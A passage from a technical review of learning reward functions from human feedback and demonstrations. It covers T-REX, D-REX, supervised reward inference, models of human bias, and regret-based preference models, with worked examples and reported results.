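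When Metz and colleagues gave the learner less feedback, every type became less useful, but comparisons lost relatively little and ratings and descriptions noticeably more. Errors affected descriptions least. Errors in ratings and comparisons made the learned rewards less like the true reward, though the agents trained on those rewards were often surprisingly robust. Moderate errors even improved some agents, particularly those trained on corrections. The team guesses that errors mostly affected pairs of similar clips, so the model learned mainly from the clear differences.

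The correlation between the learned and true rewards predicted performance poorly. On the Humanoid robot, agents came close to the experts with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true one, while on Ant, agents did poorly despite a high correlation. There are theoretical reasons to expect both results. Potential shaping can change the reward at every step without changing the best policy, and an agent can perform badly by exploiting rare errors in a reward that is accurate on most of the data. Even when the correlation on recorded data is high, evaluating a learned reward therefore requires training an agent with it and scoring the agent's behavior.

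Combining all six types gave mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward models, in one version giving more weight to models that were more certain. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the combination equalled the best single type. On Walker2d it did no better than the average of the single types, and sometimes worse. In earlier trials on HalfCheetah, every pair of types that excluded corrections, the worst type there, beat both of its components. This is a weak test of the theory that signals complement each other, because averaging trained reward models is different from combining the evidence behind them. A bad model can make the average worse even where a good model has plenty of data.

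### Misjudging how reliable the teacher is

In their main comparison, Metz and colleagues used a teacher that made no deliberate errors and a learner that assumed this. A real person may be careful with some kinds of feedback and clumsy with others. If the learner uses the same β for all of them, it will give some too much weight and others too little. In 2023, Ghosal and co-authors studied how the learner should model a person's rationality when she gives several types of feedback.

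Suppose a robot is carrying coffee past a laptop, and a person guides its arm along route A, right over the laptop, because the arm is hard to control. Later she says that she prefers route C, which avoids the laptop, to route A. If the learner assumes that both signals are equally reliable, with β = 1, it puts the probability that she wants to protect the laptop at 0.45, slightly favouring the wrong answer. If it knew that her clumsy demonstration was less reliable (β = 0.2) and her careful comparison more reliable (β = 3), the same evidence would raise the probability above 0.99.

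A learner could estimate β by testing the person on a task whose reward it already knows. If two options differ by one point of reward and she picks the better one 73% of the time, her β is about 1. If she picks it 95% of the time, her β is about 3. The estimate may not carry over to another task, since someone who steers a toy car well may struggle with a robot arm.

People may also judge something other than total reward. Metz and colleagues mention evidence that people rate behaviour relative to what they expect. For example, a person might prefer a clip of a car getting itself out of a ditch to one of a car driving slowly along an open road, even if the second car covers more ground. They tested a simulated teacher that judged each clip by how far it fell short of what an expert would have achieved from the same start. For the walking robots, its ratings nearly matched those based on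 reward, so that test can't show how well a learner would perform where the two differ.

### Misjudging what the options were

A perfectly reliable person can still mislead a learner that is wrong about which options she had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study this problem, called choice-set misspecification, in a 2020 work that Skalse and Abate cite. How much harm it does depends on which options the learner gets wrong.

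Suppose the person wants to protect the laptop but doesn't know that route B exists, so she demonstrates C. A learner that correctly models her choice as between A and C raises the probability that she wants to protect the laptop from 0.50 to 0.86. If it wrongly includes B among the routes she considered, it still raises the probability, but only to 0.73.

If furniture blocks routes B and C, she has to use A, so her choice is no evidence about the laptop. But if the learner believes that all three routes were open, its probability that she wants to protect the laptop falls from 0.50 to 0.12. After three such days it is about 0.002, and each further day makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. An experimenter would never find this problem in a simulation where the teacher and learner share the same list of routes, no matter how many times they ran it.

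## Supervision constructed from existing behaviour

Recordings of human behaviour often already exist, and several methods use an algorithm to turn them into signals that a person would otherwise have to give. Each method relies on an assumption in place of that person's judgement.

| Constructed signal | Made from | Assumption in place of human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparisons of short stretches | A few ranked runs | A stretch of a better run beats a stretch of a worse one |
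| Ranking by noise | Unranked demonstrations | The more random the actions, the worse the run |
| Ranking by time | A record of someone learning | Later attempts are better |
| Progress labels | Successful demonstrations | Later moments are closer to the goal |
| Inferred rewards | Behaviour on tasks with known rewards | People behave the same way on tasks with unknown rewards |

### Learning from poor runs

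Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. If the demonstrator plays badly, an agent that optimises this reward will usually play badly too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which instead looks for a reward that explains why some runs are better than others. Suppose a cook makes risotto three times, burning less rice each time. A learner that knows how the attempts rank can infer that a risotto with no burnt rice would be better still, even though the cook has never made one.

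T-REX starts with runs that somebody has ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives a reward r̂(s) to each state. Write Ĵ(τ) for the sum of these rewards over run τ. Training then minimises

L = −Σ log [ exp Ĵ(τⱼ) / (exp Ĵ(τᵢ) + exp Ĵ(τⱼ)) ]

where the sum covers every pair in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. The fraction is the Boltzmann probability of preferring τⱼ. If the network predicts a total of 3 for the better run and 1 for the worse one, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. With the totals the other way round, it adds 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any unranked demonstration, adds 0.69 for every pair, so training moves away from it.

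Twelve ranked runs provide only 66 pairs, which is very little for a neural network. T-REX therefore compares short stretches from different runs and labels the one from the higher-ranked run as better. In most of their Atari tests, Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of stretches. Some labels are wrong because a good run can contain bad stretches. The stretch from the better run also never started earlier than the other one, which encourages the network to give higher rewards later in the game.

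The demonstrations came from partly trained agents and, in the main tests, were ranked by true score. An agent trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It also beat the demonstrations for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, but did worse than one of the two sets of demonstrations for a third robot, Ant.

Brown and colleagues also paid workers to watch videos of the Atari runs in pairs and rank them, with six answers for each pair. The most common answer agreed with the true score for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, yet T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When the researchers added errors to a correct ranking of Hopper runs, T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of pairs wrong.

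Six answers on each of 66 pairs is at most 396 judgements per game, compared with the 5,500 that people gave Christiano and colleagues, but each one compared two videos of whole demonstrations rather than two clips of a second or two. T-REX also gets no further answers once the agent starts training, so nobody can correct a reward that turns out to be wrong, and in Hero the agent scored zero.

T-REX, trained on novice human players' runs ranked by their true scores, beat the best player in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. *TROFI* (2025) applies the same loss to offline reinforcement learning and needs a ranking of only some of the recordings.

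### Making the ranking with noise

Ranking is tedious, and many collections of demonstrations come without a ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, replaced the person who ranks with a procedure called D-REX:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Run the copy at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise acts as usual.
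3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more noise.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train a new agent on it.

By comparing runs at different noise levels, the learner can infer which features of the task matter. If a robot waiter trained to imitate the demonstrations spills more soup as ε rises, spilled soup probably lowers the reward. If it passes the same number of blue chairs at every noise level, the chairs are probably irrelevant. Brown and colleagues turned 10 demonstrations of each Atari game into 100 ranked runs, 20 at each of five noise levels, and used a single demonstration for each robot.

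The table shows scores for both methods. They used different demonstrations, so each agent's score is comparable only with the demonstration to its left.

| Game | Best ranked demonstration | T-REX | Best unranked demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
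| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration on both robots it was tested on, making eight of nine tasks in total, with no human judgement beyond the demonstrations. On HalfCheetah it scored 973 against the demonstrator's 188, even though the copy it started from averaged −116. The copy can therefore perform poorly, as long as adding noise makes it worse.

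These scores somewhat overstate how well a user could expect the methods to perform. Each is the best of three training runs, and the researchers picked it using the true score, which a user without the true reward could not do. The Q*bert results are also doubtful successes. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and the T-REX agent found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which nobody had demonstrated. Both tricks score very well, but a person who wanted an agent to play Q*bert properly might object to either.

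Pong exposes a weakness in both methods. The reward that T-REX learned favours long games in which neither side wins by much. D-REX may learn to reward only survival, because random play often ends a game early. Brown and colleagues checked this by training agents on a bonus of 1 for every step. Agents trained with D-REX did better than these agents in every game except Pong.

They also proved a condition under which an agent with a learned reward is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's total must fall short of the best possible total by more than

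ε_Φ + 2·ε_max / (1 − γ)

ε_max is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the agent's behaviour is from optimal. If ε_max = 0.01, ε_Φ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the demonstrator must fall short of optimal performance by more than 0.2 for the guarantee to hold. If γ is 0.99, the gap must exceed 2. The guarantee therefore covers demonstrators with plenty of room for improvement, and it requires the reward error to be small in every state, including those absent from the data.

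Brown and colleagues also show that seven comparisons would be enough to eliminate 99% of the space of candidate rewards if each comparison cut that space at random, but they acknowledge that nobody can sample comparisons this way in practice. Adding noise can produce any number of comparisons, but thousands of them may all give the same information, such as that spilling soup is bad.

### When more noise does not mean worse behaviour

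In the D-REX tests, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, but this need not happen in every task. Suppose a robot must choose the right action out of four, 10 times in a row, and its copied policy always succeeds without noise. Noise then replaces each action, with probability ε, with a random one. A random action is right a quarter of the time, so the robot succeeds with probability (1 − 0.75ε)¹⁰.

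| Noise level ε | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.0001% |

Nearly every run fails at the three noisiest levels, but D-REX still ranks them, so three of its ten pairs of noise levels compare failures with failures. The network can fit those labels only by using a feature other than task success that changes with noise, such as how jerkily the robot moves. The agent may then learn to move smoothly whether or not that helps with the task.

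Chen and co-authors (2021) model how performance falls with noise instead of using only the order of the noise levels. This should help in the example, because a learner that fits the flat bottom of the curve can treat the three noisiest levels as equally bad.

Cases in which noise improves behaviour are harder to handle. If a copied policy drives a robot vacuum into a corner and keeps pushing, a few random turns will free it, and a noisy run will clean more of the floor than a noiseless one. D-REX would then reward the new agent for staying in corners. The ranking is also reversed when the demonstrator is worse than random, which is why D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random. A user could check a few noisy runs by eye before trusting the ranking, but this would take some of the effort that D-REX was supposed to save.

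### Watching someone improve

A record of someone learning a task contains real mistakes, rather than the artificial ones that noise creates. Footage of an experienced cook who never burns the rice reveals little about how bad burnt rice would be. Footage from her first month shows which mistakes she made and which of them she stopped making.

Brown and colleagues tested this idea by giving T-REX the same robot runs as before, but ranked by when the learning agent produced them instead of by score. On most sets of demonstrations, the results were comparable to those with the correct ranking. This is useful because timestamps require no human judgement.

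The runs in this test came from an algorithm training on the true reward, so later runs tended to score higher on it. People improve less reliably. They have bad days, and they eventually stop getting better, after which the order of their attempts no longer indicates quality. Their goals may also change. If a cook gets faster over the years by skipping steps, a method that assumes later attempts are better will infer that she prefers the shortcuts, when she may just be tired.

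The order in which someone fixes their mistakes depends on both how much each mistake matters to them and how hard it is to fix. If a cook stops burning the rice in her first week and gets the seasoning right in her third, burnt rice may matter more to her, or it may be easier to avoid.

### Progress within a demonstration

Labels can also come from the time elapsed within a single run. If a robot takes 100 frames to complete a task, an algorithm can label frame 30 as 30% complete and train a network to predict progress from an image. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of robotics research that derives progress or preference labels from demonstrations. It cites Rank2Reward (2024), which learns shaped rewards from video, and Robometer (2026), which trains on comparisons between trajectories. Other projects, including RoboReward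 (2026), use vision-language models, networks trained on images and text, to judge how well a robot is following an instruction.

Progress labels can go wrong when a task requires the robot to undo something. Suppose that, in a 100-frame demonstration, a robot opens a jar, takes out a spoonful of rice and closes the jar again. The jar is closed in frames 30 and 95 and open in frame 45. A network that processes one image at a time and can't tell the two closed-jar frames apart will score both at about 0.63, halfway between their labels of 0.30 and 0.95. It will score the newly opened jar at 0.45. An agent rewarded with this score gets more reward by leaving the jar closed.

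The designer can avoid this by using the progress score only as a potential on top of a separate reward for finishing, so that errors in the labels don't change which policy is best. This requires somebody to define success, which is usually easier than defining progress.

A vision-language model removes the need to demonstrate each new task, but it replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The instruction "put the cup on the table" doesn't mention spilled coffee, so the model can penalise a spill only if it has learned that people dislike spills and can detect one in the image. The model's labels need checking against human judgements of the same recordings, particularly for failures that look like successes.

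### Learning how someone plans

A learner can observe how a person behaves on tasks where her goals are known, and use this to infer her goals from her behaviour on other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner that has seen her underestimate how long other tasks take can infer that she wanted to finish on time.

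Behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, so the known rewards provide the missing information. Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1 works in two stages:

1. Train a network on tasks with known rewards. It receives a map of the environment and the reward, and learns to output the demonstrator's policy, including any systematic mistakes.
2. For a task with an unknown reward, keep the network fixed and start with a guess at the reward. Compare the network's policy with the observed one, and adjust the guess by gradient descent until they match.

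Algorithm 2 does not need known rewards because it assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal agents and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator.

Shah and colleagues tested both on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a positive or negative reward. Their simulated demonstrators included an overconfident one, which underestimated its chance of slipping, and a "naive" one, which discounted hyperbolically without foreseeing that it would give in to temptation. Each demonstrator also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the possible reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward. The averages cover all 12 demonstrators, including six not listed.

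| Demonstrator | Network that assumes optimality | Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner that assumes near-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Optimal with noise | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Naive with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
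| Overconfident with noise | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Average of 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues were disappointed because a neural network only approximates planning. With an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the result from 87% to 98%. They concluded that the loss from approximating is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases.

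Their own results support a more favourable view of learning the planner. The exact planner did very well with demonstrators who were biased but consistent, and very badly with several of the noisy ones. It averaged 72% over all 12 demonstrators, well below both learning algorithms. Exact planning is therefore the better choice only when its assumption about the person is roughly right, and the planner is learned because nobody knows whether that assumption holds.

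Algorithm 2 depends heavily on starting from an optimal agent. Without that step, the rewards it inferred yielded only about 3% of the possible total. Yet this version predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids 72% of the time, more often than any other method. This illustrates Steinhardt and Evans's warning that a model can predict behaviour well and still have the wrong reward.

### From behaviour straight to reward

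Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), a method by Schwarzer and colleagues, learns to predict rewards from recorded behaviour without a model of the person. Each training task has recordings of behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. One network condenses the recordings into a list of numbers that represents the task. Another takes this list and a state, and predicts the state's reward. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error. For a new task, the user supplies only recordings, and reinforcement learning trains an agent on the predicted rewards.

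The recordings don't have to be attempts at the task. Suppose a diner's vague wave towards two cups means the left cup 70% of the time and the right cup 30% of the time, and bringing the correct cup earns a reward of 1. A well-trained network predicts a reward of 0.7 for the left cup and 0.3 for the right, so the robot brings the left one. It will be wrong 30% of the time, but nobody could do better from the wave alone. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI reaches this limit in general, given unlimited data and a suitable network. The guarantee is about average reward, so it gives no extra weight to rare disasters.

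A version of SRI came close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' grids and matched or beat Algorithm 1 with every type of demonstrator. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect this is because SRI never has to approximate a planner and then work backwards through it. If so, the planning network caused the disappointing results in 2019, and the idea of learning about biases from data was sound.

The amount of data is a serious obstacle to using human demonstrators, however. Every demonstrator in both studies was a program. SRI learned from 5,000 grids, and the data for each grid included what the demonstrator would do in every open square. At least half of the 196 squares were open, so one person would have to make about 490,000 choices to provide the same data.

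The other tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The score is 1 minus the fraction of the starting distance to the goal that remains, averaged over the whole attempt. In a pick-and-place task, the demonstrations were gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. SRI scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for agents trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored no better than zero because they tried to copy a gesture that doesn't move the object.

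In a harder version, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal on the other side of the workspace. SRI still scored 0.93 on the reaching task, close to the 0.96 that agents achieved with the true reward. It scored 0.78 on pick-and-place. This shows that even thoroughly misleading behaviour can identify a goal if it misleads consistently.

These results used 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, or 12.8 million reward labels. With 80 tasks and 1,000 labels each, the score for reaching fell only to 0.79, but the score for pick-and-place fell to 0.27. Pick-and-place needs a very accurate reward, because the arm must learn to grasp the object before it can earn the large bonus for success. In some runs the network predicted the bonus well but lost accuracy on the small rewards for grasping, and the agents never picked up the object. Schwarzer and colleagues reduced this problem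 by gradually showing the network more states from pick-and-place attempts, which required knowing how the task works.

SRI also produced rewards that agents could exploit in places the labelled states didn't cover. Fluri et al. identified this danger, and it is difficult to prevent here. An imitation method can keep the agent close to the demonstrations, but that would be pointless when the demonstrations are gestures. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent near the labelled states, or labelling more of the states it visits as it learns.

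### Predicting goals or actions

Schwarzer and colleagues used the same approach to train networks that predict the goal's position, or the correct action in each state, instead of a reward. The table compares the three kinds of network on the misleading circles, with only 80 training tasks.

| Prediction | Labels used | Reach | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 800,000 rewards | 0.81 | 0.50 |
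| Goal | 80 goal positions | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Action | 8,000 actions | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Eighty goals worked better than 800,000 rewards. One reason is that a small error in a predicted goal puts the arm slightly off target, whereas a small error in a reward can make an entirely different behaviour optimal. But the comparison favours goals, because Meta-World's hand-written controller moved the arm once the network had predicted a goal. That controller was already programmed to pick things up, which the agents trained on a predicted reward had to learn. The correct actions came from the same kind of controller.

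Predicting the goal takes less work where such a controller exists, but it doesn't help when people can't express what they want as a position or a short list of numbers. Action labels require an expert who knows the best move in every state, and the resulting policy becomes useless if the robot's motors change. With a predicted reward, the designer can train a new policy for the new motors.

### Whether people behave the same way on both kinds of task

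Algorithm 1 and SRI assume that people behave the same way on tasks with known and unknown rewards. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong. They think it is reasonable for variations of a single task, but expect people's biases to differ between tasks because people rely on task-specific rules of thumb. Schwarzer and colleagues' proof also requires the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour, and their experiments met this condition.

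SRI can make errors when a new person points differently from the people in its training data. Suppose everyone in the training data points only halfway from the centre of the table to the object they want. SRI learns to double the distance. When a new person points exactly at a cup 20 centimetres from the centre, SRI infers that the cup is 40 centimetres from the centre. More training data would increase its confidence in this wrong estimate.

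Shah and colleagues' results suggest how much such a change can matter, though they ran the comparison for another purpose. They trained networks on one kind of simulated demonstrator, either optimal or Boltzmann-noisy, and then tested them on others. With a noisy demonstrator, a network trained on optimal agents earned only 9% of the possible reward, compared with 91% for a network trained on noisy ones. With an optimal demonstrator, a network trained on noisy agents still earned 74%, compared with 87% for one trained on optimal agents. On these grids, at least, expecting too many mistakes from the demonstrator lost much less reward than expecting too few.

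For real people, tasks with known rewards are likely to be unusual in ways that affect behaviour. The reward is known when the task is a game with a score or has an obvious goal, such as avoiding obstacles while driving, and these tasks tend to be short, with quick feedback. If Alice plays a hundred one-minute games, a learner will find no sign of procrastination, so it will misinterpret her nine days of avoiding the paper just as a learner that assumed she was rational would. To learn that she procrastinates, it would need to observe her on other long, tedious tasks whose value to her was already known, perhaps because someone had asked her.

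## Removing bias from human judgements

Before anyone can remove bias from a person's judgements, somebody has to decide which parts of her behaviour are errors.

### What counts as a bias

Data alone can't show whether Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, values smoking or is only addicted, because his behaviour fits both theories. Suppose both give each cigarette he lights a probability of 95%. A learner that starts out treating the theories as equally likely will still do so after 10,000 cigarettes. An assistant that orders his shopping needs to know which is true, because it could helpfully suggest a new pack when he runs low if he values smoking, but should not if he is only addicted.

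People choose between the two theories using their experience of addiction and their insight into what others value. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn this insight into formal assumptions, or into a test of how well a theory predicts behaviour. And Bob is a fairly easy case, because most people have some idea of what addiction is like. In Davey's interview, Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Two friends who agree on everything she has ever done could still disagree about whether she is biased or values living for the moment.

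Every method for removing bias therefore relies on somebody's view of what counts as an error. That person may be the researcher who builds the human model, the designer who words the question, or the respondent herself after she has had time to think.

### Modelling the bias

Hyperbolic discounting, which explained Alice's procrastination, can also explain temptation. With a discount factor of 1/(1+d) for a delay of d days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, false beliefs and random noise. The learner also distinguishes *naive* people, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, from *sophisticated* people, who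 do.

In their test problem, a person walks across a grid to find lunch. Suppose a donut is worth 6 when she eats it and −4 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 0 when she eats it and 12 one step later. One donut shop is two steps from where she starts. The café is five steps away in another direction, and the route there passes a second branch of the donut shop after three steps. The table shows what each option is worth to her, discounted by the number of steps she has to wait.

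| Where she is | Nearest donut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/3 − 4/4 = 1 | 12/7 = 1.7 |
| Outside the second donut shop | 6 − 4/2 = 4 | 12/4 = 3 |

If she is naive, she sets off for the café and gives in on the way. A learner that assumes rational planning can explain this route only as noise, since someone who wanted a donut all along would have gone to the nearer shop. A learner that allows for naive discounting can infer from the same route that the café's value is between 7 and 16, provided everything else is known. Below 7 she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and above 16 she would have walked past the second one. A donut is worth only 2 in total, so she values the café more even though she ate the donut.

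A sophisticated person with the same tastes would foresee the temptation. She might take a seven-step route to the café that avoids the second shop, because at the start that route is worth 12/9, or about 1.3, which is more than the nearest donut is worth.

Evans and colleagues compared their learner's inferences with those of people who saw similar routes. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice rated four explanations of her next trip. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. In another, 71 people without this background explained a route in their own words. They more often mentioned a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open, or a simple preference for one shop. The learner's inferences matched theirs on the three leading kinds of explanation.

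The last experiment tested whether people infer preferences just by counting choices. Fifty people saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once, and 54% concluded that she preferred the café. The learner gave this a probability of 59%, whereas a version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts. With only 50 people, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split, so the result is better evidence that people disagree about such cases than that they attribute the donut choices to temptation.

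The experiments also use other people's opinions as the standard. If onlookers are too quick to blame temptation, a learner that matches them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues defend this standard for simple, familiar situations, where people have a lot of practice inferring what others want, but they say finding an alternative is a priority.

### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

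A learner that correctly models a person's bias can learn more from her than from a rational person. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give the example of a grid with a reward of 4 on one side and a smaller reward, worth either 1 or 0, on the other. A rational person heads for the larger reward either way, so her path reveals nothing about the smaller one. A person who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so her path shows which value it has.

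Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. In small random environments with 64 candidate rewards, seven of the eight kinds led to better reward inference than rational behaviour did, at least at their most informative strength. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

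The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four candidate rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward was, so the learner did no better than guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if their reward gave enough weight to speed. From their behaviour, the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about one half, compared with one quarter for a guess.

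*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that people's preferences are easier to identify when they make decisions under more uncertainty. If a doctor always knows who is ill, she treats exactly those patients, and we can't tell from her decisions how she weighs a missed illness against unnecessary treatment. If she is unsure and her threshold for treating is a 20% chance of illness, she must consider a missed illness four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The paper also proves that a learner can sometimes identify preferences exactly even if the person decides suboptimally.

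These benefits depend on having the right model, though it does not have to be perfect. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed Boltzmann noise but the simulated person had a different bias, its beliefs about the reward could end up less accurate than before it had seen any behaviour. In many cases, the learner did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It even did better when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness.

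That is encouraging for modelling real people, but the tests used simulated people with one bias each. Real people have several biases at once, some of which nobody has identified. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that their demonstrations reveal more. They didn't test this, and it would presumably be dangerous on a real road.

### What people compare

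A simple change to how a learner interprets answers may remove an error that most preference learning shares. The usual human model assumes that when people compare two clips of behaviour, they prefer the one with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that stays closer to the best possible decisions:

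regret of a clip = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)]

V\*(s) is the most reward that can be collected from state s onwards, and Q\*(s,a) is the most that can be collected from s if the first action is a. The sum covers every step in the clip. Suppose a van loses 1 point per move until it reaches its destination. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, and in another it makes two moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because each wrong move loses one point and undoing it loses another. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people choose the first clip.

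The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. Someone who judges by total reward prefers a clip in which a person buys a lottery ticket and wins, while someone who judges by regret may still object to buying the ticket.

Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and each move cost a small amount. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

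The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The two models' losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 57% and 54%, so neither model predicted individual answers well. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model more often produced a policy close to the best possible, but with 180 or more, both models always did.

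### Reading regret as reward

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify every optimal policy, whereas comparisons of total reward may not. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every move doesn't change how clips of equal length compare on total reward. But in the van example it turns the penalty of 1 per move into a bonus of 1, so the best policy is to drive around forever.

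*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes that they judge by total reward. It then treats the negative of each step's regret as that step's reward. Where actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, this negative is

r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

This is potential shaping with V\* as the potential. The mistaken learner therefore recovers a shaped version of the true reward, which has the same optimal policies and may be easier to learn from. This could help explain why the usual model often works in practice even though people don't follow it.

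The mistake becomes more serious if the environment changes. Suppose a new road gives the van a shortcut that starts by heading away from its destination. The true reward, a penalty per move and a bonus for arriving, still leads to the best route. The mistaken reward still penalises the first move of the shortcut, because that was a bad move on the old map. The comparisons still don't determine whether to add a constant to every step's reward, so the learner needs another way to ensure that finishing the journey is worthwhile.

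### Training the respondent

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a designer can try to get people to judge the way a preference model assumes, instead of finding a model that fits how they already judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed people each path's total reward or regret, taught them to calculate one of the two, or only changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by total reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret they asked which reflected "better decision-making".

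| Change | Intended basis for judgement | People per group | Did answers fit it better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Total reward | 39 to 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 42 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | Total reward | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach the calculation | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in another game | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
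| Teach it in another game | Regret | 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Change the question | Total reward | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 | No significant change | Yes |

Displaying the number works well but isn't practical, because the designer would already need to know the reward. Changing the question is by far the easiest of the three to apply, but its effects were small. The judgements in the last column are suggestive at best, because they come from comparing curves by eye rather than from a statistical test, and each group had only 9 or 10 people.

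Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but one of their results is an exception. People trained to calculate total reward gave answers that fitted the learner's assumption much better, yet the reward learned from those answers was worse. They attribute this to the limited information in comparisons of total reward. People can therefore follow the assumed rule more closely while giving the learner less of the information it needs, which is a reason to choose the rule carefully before training anyone to follow it.

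Calculating regret seems to have tired people. Those who learned it in one game and then applied it in another reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned total reward. The people trained on regret may also have had less to gain, since untrained people already judged largely by regret.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the reward on the path and the prospects from where it ended. The question instead shifted answers significantly towards judging by regret, while a question designed to encourage that had no significant effect. A designer therefore has to test a new question on people before relying on it.

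Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other recent work that supports the same conclusion for language models. Buyl and co-authors reported in 2025 that people who compare a model's answers have a lot of discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness, and often reach different judgements. D'Alonzo and co-authors argued in 2026 that collecting such judgements is a form of survey design. On this view, people's responses depend partly on the question and the interface used to ask it.

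### Allowing more thought

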